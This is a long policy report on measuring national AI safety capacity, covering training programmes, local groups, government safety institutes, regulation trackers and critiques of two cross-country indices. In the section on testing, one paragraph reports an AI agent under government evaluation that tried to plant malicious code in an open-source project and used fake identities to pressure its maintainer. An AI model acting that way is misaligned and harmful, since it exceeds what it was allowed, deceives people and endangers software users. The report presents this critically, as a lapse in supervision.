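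Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly won a place on a programme with those who narrowly missed one, because their abilities should be about the same. Eighteen months later, the evaluator would look up how many in each group worked full-time on AI safety. Programmes already have applicants' scores and names, though they would need a lawful basis for using them. The main difficulty is that cohorts are small, from about a dozen people to 60, so several programmes would have to pool their data. A small country's only course could not run the study alone.

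Someone with experience at ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, objected to comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants, the last admitted and the first rejected. They said the three best participants often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and this comparison would reveal little about those three. The objection is reasonable and also applies to national assessments, because a country's whole result may depend on two or three people, and an average conversion rate will not show whether it has them.

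### Growing from local groups in Europe

Counting each step assumes that organisations exist to run it. *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, by an organiser in Zürich, proposes a sequence for building them. Volunteers start a local group in one city, which is cheap and shows whether anyone is interested. A successful group grows into a national organisation that can teach in the country's language and connect researchers with politicians and companies. Strong national organisations then form an international network, which can pay for new groups in countries that have none.

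The examples in the proposal do not all follow this order. A few volunteers started AI Safety Bulgaria in 2024 with courses for the whole country, and by mid-2025 they were only beginning to build up meetings in Sofia. In France, students from four universities worked nationally from the start, and their organisation, EffiSciences, later produced CeSIA. The British AI Security Institute began with £100 million from the government. The clearest case of a local group becoming national is an effective altruism organisation in Switzerland. An assessor should not mark a country down for having a national network but few local groups, because Bulgaria and France both started that way.

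Europe has a modest international network. *Announcing the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)* describes how researchers and field-builders founded it in 2023 because groups in the region had little contact with each other. The network advises anyone starting a city or national group, but reserves most of its hands-on support for people who spend, or might eventually spend, at least 20 hours a week on this work. It also helped recruit the first director of a Dutch organisation. In *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, the network promised to handle applications and administration for its shared course centrally so that local organisers could concentrate on their members.

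But ENAIS lacked the funds to pay the people who led the discussions in that round. The Zürich organiser thinks that ENAIS has stayed small because of its funding and because national organisations are still weak. A country's membership of the network shows that someone there is in touch with organisers elsewhere, but not that anyone is paid.

### Low- and middle-income countries

Dependence on foreign money has had more serious effects in poorer countries. In 2023, an organiser who had worked with Brazilian students and talked to dozens of people running similar projects elsewhere described three phases of funding. Until November 2022, money was easy to get and experimental projects started in many countries. Then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor, collapsed. Other funders became slow and cautious, and many projects stopped. From March 2023, after the release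 of ChatGPT and a widely reported open letter about AI risk, the public took more interest and funding gradually returned, though for fewer projects.

In some cases funding returned only after organisers had left, because those who helped to pay their families' bills could not wait several months for the next grant and took other work. A census of groups in October 2022 would have counted a good many that had disappeared or gone quiet by spring. Survival and domestic funding therefore deserve as much attention as the number of groups. The account is one person's and lumps together very different countries, as its author admits, but the same thing could plausibly happen wherever a single foreign donor pays for most of the work.

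There is even less to count in most of Africa. In *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, Oladimeji (2026), who organises AI safety courses in Nigeria, argues that advanced AI is arriving in African countries before they have the institutions to govern it, and that weak oversight there can itself lead to catastrophe. African delegates are taking part in international negotiations over rules that may last for decades, with almost no exposure to AI safety. He adds that developers mostly use Western annotators and texts to teach models how to behave, and that the models' responses are often wrong for West African users, for example about mental distress.

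The figure of 1.4 billion shows how many people the rules will affect. It is less useful as an estimate of missing capacity, which depends on how many people could do the work if someone trained and paid them. The best evidence on this comes from people who have tried to build that capacity. Oladimeji reports that participants in his courses consistently ask why nobody has brought them this before. The founder of a hub in Lisbon similarly found that interested people were already there but had nowhere to go. Where no group exists, an assessor would learn more by advertising one course and counting the applicants than by recording a zero.

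However, the course has to be in a language that people understand. *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety* describes an attempt to write a flyer for schoolchildren in Gombe, in northern Nigeria. It reports that Hausa had no established words for the main ideas and that the nearest phrases often failed to convey the meaning. A low number of applicants there might be due more to an unclear flyer than to a lack of interest in the town.

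### Finding the groups that a directory misses

Counts usually start with an online map of AI safety communities. An organiser who searched it for gaps found seven communities in Africa, only three of which had a website, and none in South Korea or in seven of the European Union's 27 member states. These figures are a reasonable first look, but a listed community may not be very active. The same organiser described Jakarta's community as a WhatsApp group and Japan's as never having become a continuous hub. An assessor could check activity by asking each group when it last met and how many people came, which would take a few days for most countries.

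A group that is missing altogether is harder to notice. Oladimeji first wrote that the people doing AI safety work in Africa could be "counted on two hands". A reader then pointed him to the ILINA Program, to a hub at the University of Cape Town and to a new centre called CASA, which he had not heard of. He replied that the field was "more alive than it appears from the outside". A foreign assessor is likely to overlook several such centres if an organiser in Nigeria can overlook one.

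Communities with ties to effective altruism are easier to find because they use the same forum, attend the same conferences and apply to the same funders. Domestic academic and civil society work often appears in none of these places. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reports a discussion in which researchers from that institute, the Global Center on AI Governance and a Ghanaian health AI company talked about AI safety in terms of weak cybersecurity, data literacy and discrimination. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, the paper behind the discussion, finds meaningful activity in only five countries: Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. Nigeria, where Oladimeji teaches, is not among them, perhaps because the paper focused on national efforts.

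Part of this disagreement is about what AI safety includes. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* distinguishes risks that come from a model's capabilities from those that arise when particular institutions use the model on particular people. Many of the harms in Africa are of the second kind, and an assessor who looks only for work on frontier models will miss the organisations that deal with them. But counting every digital rights group as an AI safety organisation would be too broad. It makes sense to apply the written definition used for research and to list separately the groups that fall just outside it, since they may have the staff and contacts to take on AI safety work.

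An assessor can also estimate how many groups remain unfound, by borrowing a method that biologists use to count animals. It requires two lists compiled independently, for example one from the online map and one from local academics and journalists. Suppose that the map gives 10 groups, the local list gives 12, and four appear on both:

estimated total = 10 × 12 ÷ 4 = 30

The two lists together contain 18 different groups, so about 12 are still missing. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It is also probably too low, because well-connected groups are more likely to appear on both lists, and a larger overlap lowers the estimated total.

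## How can government action on AI safety be measured?

Governments leave more public records than local groups and courses do, so an assessor will rarely be short of evidence of government action. But much of this evidence takes little effort to produce. A minister can sign a declaration in an afternoon, while an inspectorate that fines companies needs a law, a budget and several years of recruitment. It therefore helps to rank the evidence by the effort and resources each action requires, and to give more weight to actions a government would be unlikely to take unless it were serious.

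### From signatures to enforcement

| Step | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a declaration | The government accepts the problem in principle | Whether anyone will work on it |
| Publishing a strategy | Officials have agreed on aims | Whether the aims have money behind them |
| Founding an institute | A named body is responsible | Whether it has staff |
| Funding and staffing it | People are available to do the work | Whether they can get access to advanced models |
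| Testing models | The staff have the skills, and a developer cooperates | Whether anyone acts on the findings |
| Making binding rules | The state can require something of companies | Whether anyone checks |
| Enforcing the rules | Officials have used their powers on a real company | Whether harm became less likely |

Countries do not have to take these steps in order. The European Union began with rules in its AI Act. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the European Commission gave its AI Office the duties of a safety institute only later, when an international network of institutes was forming. Britain has tested advanced models for years without a law requiring companies to submit them.

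Signing an international declaration is weak evidence of government action on AI safety because so many governments do it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that only ten jurisdictions had launched an AI safety institute by February 2025.

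Strategies vary more, so an assessor has to read them. In July 2024 the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise and regulate AI safety. The decision did not specify the risks, and the official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A strategy is better evidence if it names a responsible body, a sum of money and a deadline.

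Germany signed the founding statement of the international network of AI safety institutes in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but its National Security Council decided to create an institute only two years later, in June 2026. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, found four cities competing to host it that September and no agreement on its purpose. The digital industry association wanted it to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted it to cover privacy, employment and healthcare as well. A yes-or-no indicator of whether Germany has an institute would not show that the government had decided to create one but its location and purpose were still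 unsettled.

### Comparing the institutes

The British and American figures below are from 2026, and the others are from the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 comparison.

| Body | Mandate | Money and staff | Legal power over companies | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests advanced models, researches safeguards, works with security agencies | About US$80 million a year; roughly 100 staff | None | Voluntary; tests some models before release |
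| US centre (CAISSI) | Evaluates the safety and capabilities of models | US$10 million a year; no permanent director | None | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act, draws up codes of practice, evaluates models | €46.5 million to set up | Regulator | Evaluates general-purpose models for systemic risk |
| Singapore's institute | Tests models, researches safe design and the labelling of AI content | S$50 million to set up, in 2022 | None | Had tested a frontier model by 2024 |

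Budgets are comparable only over the same period, and some published totals seem to cover several years. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports £360 million (about $480 million) for the British institute and about $10 million for the year for its American counterpart, an apparent ratio of 48 to one. But the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the American annual budget at about one-eighth of the British one. That implies about $80 million a year for Britain, so the £360 million presumably covers about six years. Canada's C$50 million was for five years, or roughly US$7 million a year, not far below the American figure. Set-up grants, such as those in the last two rows of the table, can't be converted to annual figures.

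Staff numbers have a similar problem. The worldwide headcount of AI safety researchers listed 50 technical staff at the British institute, half the newspaper's figure, and both figures could be right. For judging testing capacity, the useful number is how many people can design and run an evaluation.

The Centre for Future Generations also looked at how quickly institutes hired. The American institute appointed a well-known researcher, Paul Christiano, as its head of AI safety 74 days into its set-up. The EU AI Office had no head of its safety unit and no chief scientist after more than 104 days. Hiring speed is a good early indicator because it shows whether a new body can offer attractive jobs and get round slow civil service procedures, but it is a poor guide to later years. In April 2026 the American centre's new director lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a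 few months.

An institute's access to models is harder to interpret. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. Some companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British because they did the best work, so access is partly a sign of skill. But Wählisch points out that an institute which depends on voluntary access has a reason not to criticise a company too forcefully. Two institutes with equal access may therefore differ a good deal in what they are willing to publish. Such an institute also cannot make a company delay a release or strengthen its safeguards, and the company can advertise that a government tested its model without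 disclosing what the testers found.

An assessor should also ask what happened after each test. The leader of the British institute's red team, the staff who attack models to find weaknesses, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems the team reports and then inform the institute. This account is useful, but it comes only from the institute and covers only the companies that chose to cooperate.

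Testing can also cause harm if the testers are careless. In July 2026 an AI agent that the British institute was evaluating tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and created fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve it. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively watching it. Its staff found the problem themselves, disclosed it and set out to change their practices. Counting completed tests would not reveal this lapse in supervision, and counting disclosed incidents might be worse, because it would favour institutes that do not disclose theirs.

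### Changes of name and purpose

Many trackers measure government action on AI safety only by whether a country has an AI safety institute. The two oldest institutes have dropped "safety" from their names.

The British government turned a taskforce on frontier AI into the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyber attacks, and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute is a directorate of the science ministry, so ministers can change its purpose without passing a law.

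The American changes went further. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, as Wählisch describes, gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name appears to follow from an executive order that federal agencies should call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports on the order from inside NASA. The centre's parent agency also removed "Safety Institute" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations, whose new aims include adoption and innovation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. One of the consortium's six task groups still works on chemical and biological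 security.

The international network has also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It has the same ten members as in 2024, and it completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026.

Whether a country has a body called an AI safety institute is a poor measure of government action. Britain and the United States each had one in 2024 but do not in 2026, while Australia had none in 2024 and now has one. This measure would place Australia ahead of Britain in 2026, which is implausible. Britain still has an institute under a different name, and Australia's new institute has signed a cooperation agreement with it, as ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports.

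If the assessor accepts successor bodies under any name, all three countries get a yes, but the indicator does not capture real changes in the American centre. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, and the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to transfer three senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both may be true. An assessor could separately record who must approve a report before publication.

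The centre may still be working without publishing its results. In October the company Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions, developed with the centre to study how much models help with potentially harmful work, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The centre also has a role in the government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it. A count of public test reports would measure openness as well as activity, so an assessor should record the number of American tests as "unknown" rather than zero.

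Membership of the network does not show whether a country has an AI safety institute. Australia joined in 2024, well before it had an institute, and India has an institute but is not a member. China is not a member either, and it is even harder to decide what counts as an institute there.

### China's network of existing bodies

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, where its organisers presented it as China's version of an AI safety institute. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups within the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people and read hundreds of Chinese documents, found that its main role was to represent China in international discussions. It also advises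 the government. Its leaders credibly claim official support, but its exact relationship with the state is unclear, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

Several of the association's members test models, though the association itself does not. Their tests cover outputs ranging from content that the government considers harmful to China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. An assessor looking for a separate state agency that evaluates frontier models would record nothing for China, even though people in state-backed organisations there do this work.

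Canada, France and India also spread the work across existing organisations, so this network structure is fairly common. Institutes that share it can have different purposes. The Chinese association focuses on catastrophic risks, whereas neither France nor India mentioned that advanced AI might be difficult to control when they announced their institutes in January 2025.

It is better for an assessor to ask which functions someone performs with the state's backing, and to name the organisation responsible for each: testing models, researching safeguards, advising ministers, and dealing with other countries' institutes. This treats agencies and networks equally, but it makes it easier to exaggerate capacity, since almost any country could list a university laboratory and a ministry and call them a network. A reasonable safeguard is to count a network's launch as new capacity only if it brought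 money, staff or a written mandate that its members did not have before. By that standard, the association added a channel for diplomacy and a more prominent platform for experts who worry about catastrophic risks. Its members could already test models, so counting both them and the association would count that capacity twice.

### Readiness for private verification

Some governments may prefer to leave much of the testing to private organisations. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) examines how ready they are to do this. Fathom is an American non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which licensed private bodies compete to check whether AI systems meet set standards. Companies volunteer for the checks, and those that pass gain a trusted label and more certainty about their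 legal position.

The study draws on over 50 interviews that Fathom commissioned in early 2026 with regulators and other policymakers, people from industry, and members of civil society groups in Britain, France, Brussels, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Fathom concluded that readiness follows a pattern consistent enough to assess across jurisdictions. Its full study describes five factors that affect where third-party evaluation can become established.

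The interviews probably captured information that no public record contains, such as whether regulators would trust a private tester's results. But there were only eight or nine per jurisdiction on average, and all six jurisdictions belong to the international network of institutes. To show that the five factors separate ready countries from unready ones, Fathom would also have to apply them to countries that have done very little on AI safety.

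Fathom has an interest in the answer because it has spent years developing the model. Legislators in California, Ohio and Virginia have introduced bills based on it, and Fathom is working with partners in Britain and the European Union to spread it. Fathom takes no money from companies, so its interest is in the policy rather than profit. But a study of readiness for private verification assumes that countries should want it. A government that prefers to employ its own testers could look unready for Fathom's model and still have more capacity for AI safety than one that welcomes it.

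### The AI Regulation Map

Fathom covered six jurisdictions in some depth. The AI Regulation Map covers 196 countries with almost no staff. Ria, a software engineer in Chile, began it as her final project at an ML4Good bootcamp in 2024. It scores each country from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What a high score means | In the maturity index? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation status | Comprehensive binding rules across sectors | Yes |
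| Policy lever | Many instruments, with funding and support for compliance | Yes |
| Enforcement level | Routine audits and published penalties | Yes |
| Governance type | Authority spread over agencies, courts and states | No |
| Actor involvement | Industry, academics and civil society help to shape policy | No |

Each dimension is the average of four sub-indicators, which also run from 1 to 5 and have written definitions. The maturity index is the average of the first three dimensions, so their twelve sub-indicators count equally. Ria left out the other two dimensions because they describe how a country governs, not how well.

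A score of 5 represents the current global frontier, set by the two or three most advanced jurisdictions. The European Union scores 5 on regulation status because of its AI Act. When the leaders advance, the standard for a 5 rises, and the score of a country that has changed nothing can fall. If one of its sub-indicators drops from 4 to 3, the dimension loses 0.25 and the maturity index about 0.08. If all four drop by one point, the index loses 0.33. The score helps show whether a country is keeping up, but a minister cannot tell from it alone whether last year's law improved matters, because a rising standard may cancel out a real improvement.

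Claude, Anthropic's language model, does the research and the scoring. On the first of each month, an automated process has it re-examine every country whose record is old or marked low-confidence. Where the OECD's policy database covers a country, Claude scores against those records, which should reduce invented facts. Ria publishes the data and the instructions to the model. She says that nobody has audited the scores, that Claude can misread or miss things, especially in other languages, and that she has no background in policy. Such regulation also affects Anthropic, which is another reason for an audit, though there is no sign that this has biased the scores.

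Claude rescores only some countries in each monthly update, so neighbouring countries on the map may have scores from different months, measured against different frontiers. Ria thinks that if a country's score falls without any change in its law, the frontier has most likely advanced. But Claude could equally have judged the same evidence differently the second time. Having Claude score an unchanged set of records several times would show how much its scoring varies.

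The map helps assessors find laws and documents in unfamiliar countries, and its sources are more useful than its scores. It measures AI regulation in general, so rules on matters such as discrimination in hiring can raise a country's score without doing much about advanced AI.

### Laws on paper

The main objection to measuring government action in this way is that it treats laws as capacity. Legislators can copy a statute from another country in a few months, while the officials who would apply it may not exist. Two invented countries show what this does to the maturity index:

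| | Regulation status | Policy lever | Enforcement level | Maturity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country C | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Country D | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.67 |

An index of government action on AI safety can give the same score to a country with impressive laws that nobody enforces and a country with modest rules whose officials audit companies and publish the penalties.

Enforcement is observable, and an assessor can count it separately. Ria's site already allows this. One of its views plots enforcement against regulation status, and Countries C and D would appear far apart on it. The index still hides this difference through averaging. Composite scores can also omit enforcement. In its latest surveys of how governments make regulations of all kinds, the OECD asked new questions about compliance and enforcement but used none of them in its composite indicators, according to its *Reader's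 guide*.

Enforcement records have weaknesses too. A country may have issued no penalties because it has no inspectors, because it has no companies to inspect, or because its law's duties have not yet begun. Few countries are home to a developer of frontier models, so most will issue almost no fines however capable their officials are. An assessor can learn more from earlier stages of enforcement by counting the inspectors in post, the investigations they have opened and closed, and the corrections they have ordered. The assessment should list these figures alongside the number of companies the law covers and the date its duties began.

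Measurements of government action also depend on which level of government's laws are counted. The AI Act applies in all 27 EU member states, so counting it does not help compare their capacity. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the US federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. A single national score would have to combine a state's law with the federal government's opposition to it.

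Counting laws can also make a country look weaker than it is. The British institute has a hundred staff and early access to models without an AI safety statute, so a measure based on regulation and enforcement could give Britain little credit for either. An assessor who records testing, rules and enforcement separately would see that Britain has testers despite having no such statute, and that Country C has no inspectors to enforce its law.

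## What do existing cross-country assessments of AI safety readiness measure and find?

The AI Regulation Map covers only government action. Two other assessments cover AI safety more broadly, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, had a leading part in both. His group's *Global Index for AI Safety*, published in February 2025, scores each of 40 countries out of 100. The second assessment is part of *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing organisation that brings together officials, companies and researchers. Zeng led the report jointly with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. This assessment covers 24 countries and gives none of them an overall score.

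Five other authors of the index belong to the small group that wrote the second report, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Chinese public research funds paid for the index. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and several European universities contributed to the second report. Companies' own safety documents can count as evidence for their countries. There is no obvious sign that any of this favoured China, which came third in the index.

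### How the Global Index turns records into scores

| Pillar | What the group counted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity; AI incidents | Indices and data from the International Telecommunication Union and the OECD |
| National institutions | AI safety institutes, networks, laboratories and consortiums | The group's own search |
| Governance instruments | Laws; technical and policy frameworks | The group's own search |
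| Research | AI safety papers; patents | A computer science bibliography; World Intellectual Property Organization data |
| International participation | Participation in ten declarations, meetings and commitments | Lists of participants |
| Existential safety | Strategies against AI risks to humanity's survival | The group's own judgement for governments; company grades from the Future of Life Institute |

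The pillars contain 12 dimensions in all. Raw counts differ enormously between countries, so the group rescaled the incident and participation figures, using a method from its broader index of AI governance. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, explain the method in an edition that came out five months after the safety index. The first step is:

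score = 50 + 25 × (country's value − average value) ÷ standard deviation

(The text calls the divisor the variance, but the formula makes sense only with the standard deviation.) Results above 100 become 100, and results below 0 become 0. Suppose the average country had 300 incidents, with a standard deviation of 200. A country with 500 incidents would get 75, and countries with 700 and 1,500 would both get 100. To separate countries that a single pass would bunch together, the group then removes one band of scores, rescales the remaining countries, and repeats this until it has four bands.

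A score on this scale gives a country's position relative to the rest of the sample. A score of 50 is average, and the average country may be badly prepared. If the group added twenty countries with very few incidents, the scores of the original forty would shift even if nothing had changed in those countries.

The index describes its method for scoring institutions and laws only as a "public information survey". It does not explain how many points a law earns or whether a second institution raises a country's score. The broader index is clearer, giving 100 points for a comprehensive AI law in force, 50 for a published draft, and none for a plan without a draft.

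The only weights in the safety index are in the last pillar, where governments count for 60 per cent and companies for 40 per cent. In the broader index, Zeng and colleagues take unweighted averages of dimensions and then of pillars. The calculations below assume they did the same here, which makes each pillar worth a sixth of the total, or up to 16.7 points.

### What the ranking depends on

The United States came first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7. These differences are small. An extra 11.4 points on any one pillar would have brought China level with the United Kingdom. South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada follow with scores between 70.3 and 60.1. Some of the evidence behind the scores of nine countries is as follows:

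| Country (rank) | Score | Institutions listed | Laws or frameworks listed | Initiatives joined, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (1) | 76.0 | 2 | Both | 10 |
| United Kingdom (2) | 74.6 | 2 | Both | 9 |
| China (3) | 72.7 | 1 | Both | 7 |
| France (8) | 54.5 | 1 | Framework | 7 |
| Germany (9) | 49.4 | 0 | Both | 5 |
| Netherlands (12) | 40.2 | 0 | Framework | 5 |
| Argentina (13) | 27.9 | 1 | Neither | 0 |
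| Italy (14) | 27.7 | 0 | Neither | 4 |
| Peru (40) | 15.8 | 0 | Neither | 0 |

The group listed national AI safety institutions for nine countries. Eight of these countries hold the top eight places, and the other, Argentina, ranks lower. Having an institution probably raises a country's score a good deal, although countries that have one also tend to publish more and attend more summits.

Ranks below twelfth mean very little because the scores are so close together. The Netherlands is 12.3 points ahead of Argentina, but only 12.1 points separate Argentina from Peru, which is last. Argentina, Italy, India and Russia are within half a point of each other, so a small change in method could put them in any order.

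The list of laws is the weakest part of the evidence. The group acknowledges that most of them concern cybersecurity or information security. The American entry is a 2015 Senate bill on sharing information about cyber attacks, China's is its Cybersecurity Law, and South Africa's is a 2017 cybercrime bill. The list omits the European Union's AI Act, which was already in force, so France and the Netherlands have no law listed, while Germany has one on information technology security. The text also includes New Zealand but not Singapore among the nine countries with both a law and a framework, whereas the index's table shows both for Singapore and only a framework for New Zealand.

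Some institutions existed mostly on paper. The French entry, for example, is an agreement that two public bodies signed in May 2024 to set up an evaluation programme.

### Argentina's AI unit

Argentina's entry is the Artificial Intelligence Unit Applied to Security (UIAAS, its Spanish initials). The security ministry created it in July 2024 through *Resolución 710/2024* (Ministerio de Seguridad, 2024). Under the resolution, the unit's mission is to use artificial intelligence to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime. The ministry's director of cybercrime heads the unit, and its members come from the federal police and security forces.

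The resolution lists eleven functions, including patrolling social networks and the dark web, using facial recognition to find wanted people in live camera footage, and predicting crimes from records of past ones. The unit may also build profiles of suspects, fly surveillance drones and defuse explosives with robots. The function closest to AI safety is detecting attacks on computer networks, which is ordinary cybersecurity work done with AI. None of the functions involves testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour, researching how such systems fail or advising the government about their risks. According to the resolution, the measure requires no spending.

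The unit's head said in La Nación's *Cómo funcionará la plataforma de ciberpatrullaje que anunció Patricia Bullrich* (2024) that its purpose was to improve procedures already in use. Other Argentines saw the unit itself as a risk. In CELS's *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública* (2024), seven rights groups, including Amnesty International's Argentine section, asked the ministry for information about the unit. A bill by five members of Congress (Biasi, Schlotthauer and colleagues, 2024) would annul the resolution.

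The Spanish word *seguridad* means both safety and security, which may explain why a police unit was mistakenly listed as an AI safety institution. A full mark for institutions would be worth 16.7 points, and without those points Argentina would score 11.2 and rank last. Even a mark of 73 on that pillar would account for Argentina's entire lead over Peru. Italy, which ranks one place below Argentina, took part in four of the ten initiatives and had 810 AI safety papers by the index's count.

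Another index, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), assesses 135 countries on how far they govern AI in ways that protect human rights. It lowers a country's final score if assessors find credible evidence that its government uses AI systems with unacceptable risks. If they judge that live facial recognition or crime prediction poses such risks, the same police unit could raise Argentina's score in one index and lower it in the other.

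An assessor could have avoided the mistake by reading the article of the resolution that sets out the unit's mission, and could do the same kind of check for all nine countries on the list in an afternoon.

### Incidents as a mark against a country

The first pillar of the index averages a country's score on the International Telecommunication Union's Global Cybersecurity Index with the number of AI incidents that the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor records for that country. A higher cybersecurity score raises the pillar score, and more recorded incidents lower it. The group describes a low pillar score as a sign of more exposed safety problems and more pressure on government.

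Pressure on a government is worth measuring, but it is not the same as a lack of capacity. A country where millions of people use AI every day will have more incidents than one where hardly anyone does, even if its regulators are much better. If two countries have identical institutes, laws and researchers, and each use of AI is equally risky, the country with ten times as much AI use will have ten times as many incidents and a lower score. The other country could keep its higher score simply by using less AI.

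The broader index also subtracts points for exposure to AI risk. On the pillar that includes this exposure, high-income countries average 71 and the others average 72. Zeng and colleagues attribute the poorer countries' slight lead partly to their lower exposure. On the pillar for strategies, laws and other governance instruments, high-income countries average 58 and the others average 38.

Incident counts also depend on whether anyone reports the incidents. The safety index lists 366 incidents worldwide for 2022, 3,902 for 2023 and 7,979 for 2024, up to October. AI use grew after the release of ChatGPT, but greater press attention probably explains much of the tenfold increase in a single year. A country with a free press and many technology journalists may therefore lose points because its incidents become public.

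It would be fairer to count what the authorities did after an incident. The World Internet Conference report does this by giving countries credit for official records of handling specific AI incidents. But a country must have handled at least one actual incident since 2024 to reach either of the top two tiers for incident reporting, so a small country with an excellent reporting system and no incidents cannot reach them. For emergency response, the same report accepts an exercise in place of an actual incident, and a similar rule would help for incident reporting.

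### No government with an existential safety strategy

For the last pillar, the group looked for government strategies against existential risks from AI and recorded none in any of the 40 countries. Unlike most of the index, this finding does not rely on comparing countries with one another, but it does depend on what the group would have accepted as a strategy, and the index includes no written criteria for that. Signing the Bletchley declaration was evidently not sufficient, since many of these governments had signed it.

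Every government scored zero on this part of the pillar, so it does not distinguish between countries. If the pillars count equally, this part is worth ten of the 100 points, so no country could score above 90.

The company part does separate countries, but a country can gain points for being home to a company with only a D. It uses 2024 grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, for six companies in three countries. Anthropic had the best grade, a D+, followed by Google DeepMind with a D and OpenAI with a D−. xAI, Meta and China's Zhipu AI each got an F. The other 37 countries had no company on the list, so they could not earn any points for industry, however carefully their governments had considered AI safety.

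The grades have hardly changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) covers eight companies. It gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D for existential safety and the other five an F. The two additional companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, are both Chinese, so an update would still give points only to the same three countries.

### From yes-or-no facts to tiers

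The second assessment divides readiness into six dimensions, 22 secondary indicators and 130 yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether an official channel for reporting AI incidents exists. It does not use averages to judge a country. For each answer, it records the source document's publisher, title, date and web address. Laws and institutions count only if they existed on 31 August 2026, and actions such as penalties or exercises count only if they took place between January 2024 and that date.

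Several of the rules address faults in the earlier index. A law counts only if it specifically addresses AI, which excludes the general cybersecurity laws. EU rules that apply directly count for France, Germany and Italy. A rule counts as implemented only if there is a record of someone applying it. The report also leaves out military AI, whereas two of the ten initiatives in the index came from summits on military uses.

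The assessor then uses the answers to give each secondary indicator a tier of S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The assessor starts with the conditions for S and works down until the country meets all the conditions for a tier. Other strengths cannot make up for a missing condition.

Indicator 2.1, on safety research and the ability to assess risks, has six factual questions. The tiers follow from them in this way:

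| Tier | Conditions |
|---|---|
| S | A national research body or programme, dedicated state funding, an official method for assessing risk, and a state research report since 2024 |
| A | A national research body or programme, a state research report, and either funding or a method |
| B | A national research body or programme, a method or a state report |
| C | Published safety research from any domestic institution, or participation in international research or joint evaluations |
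| D | None of the conditions for C or above |

Three invented countries show the results:

| | Country E | Country F | Country G |
|---|---|---|---|
| National research body or programme | No | No | Yes |
| Dedicated state funding | No | No | Yes |
| Official risk method | No | No | No |
| State research report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published research | 400 papers | None | 3 papers |
| International research | Yes | No | No |
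| Tier | C | B | A |

Country E has by far the most research but is in the lowest tier, C. If its universities published 4,000 papers instead of 400, it would stay there, because the question is only whether any papers exist. Country F reaches tier B with one government report. A large state fund for safety research would not move Country E out of tier C unless the assessor also counted the fund as a national research programme.

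This order makes sense as a measure of what a government has organised. Officials in Country F have at least examined the subject, while Country E's government may never have spoken to its own researchers. But the indicator is named for safety research capacity, and it would badly mislead a funder looking for researchers. The earlier index has almost the opposite weakness, since it counts papers but does not measure whether anyone in government can use them.

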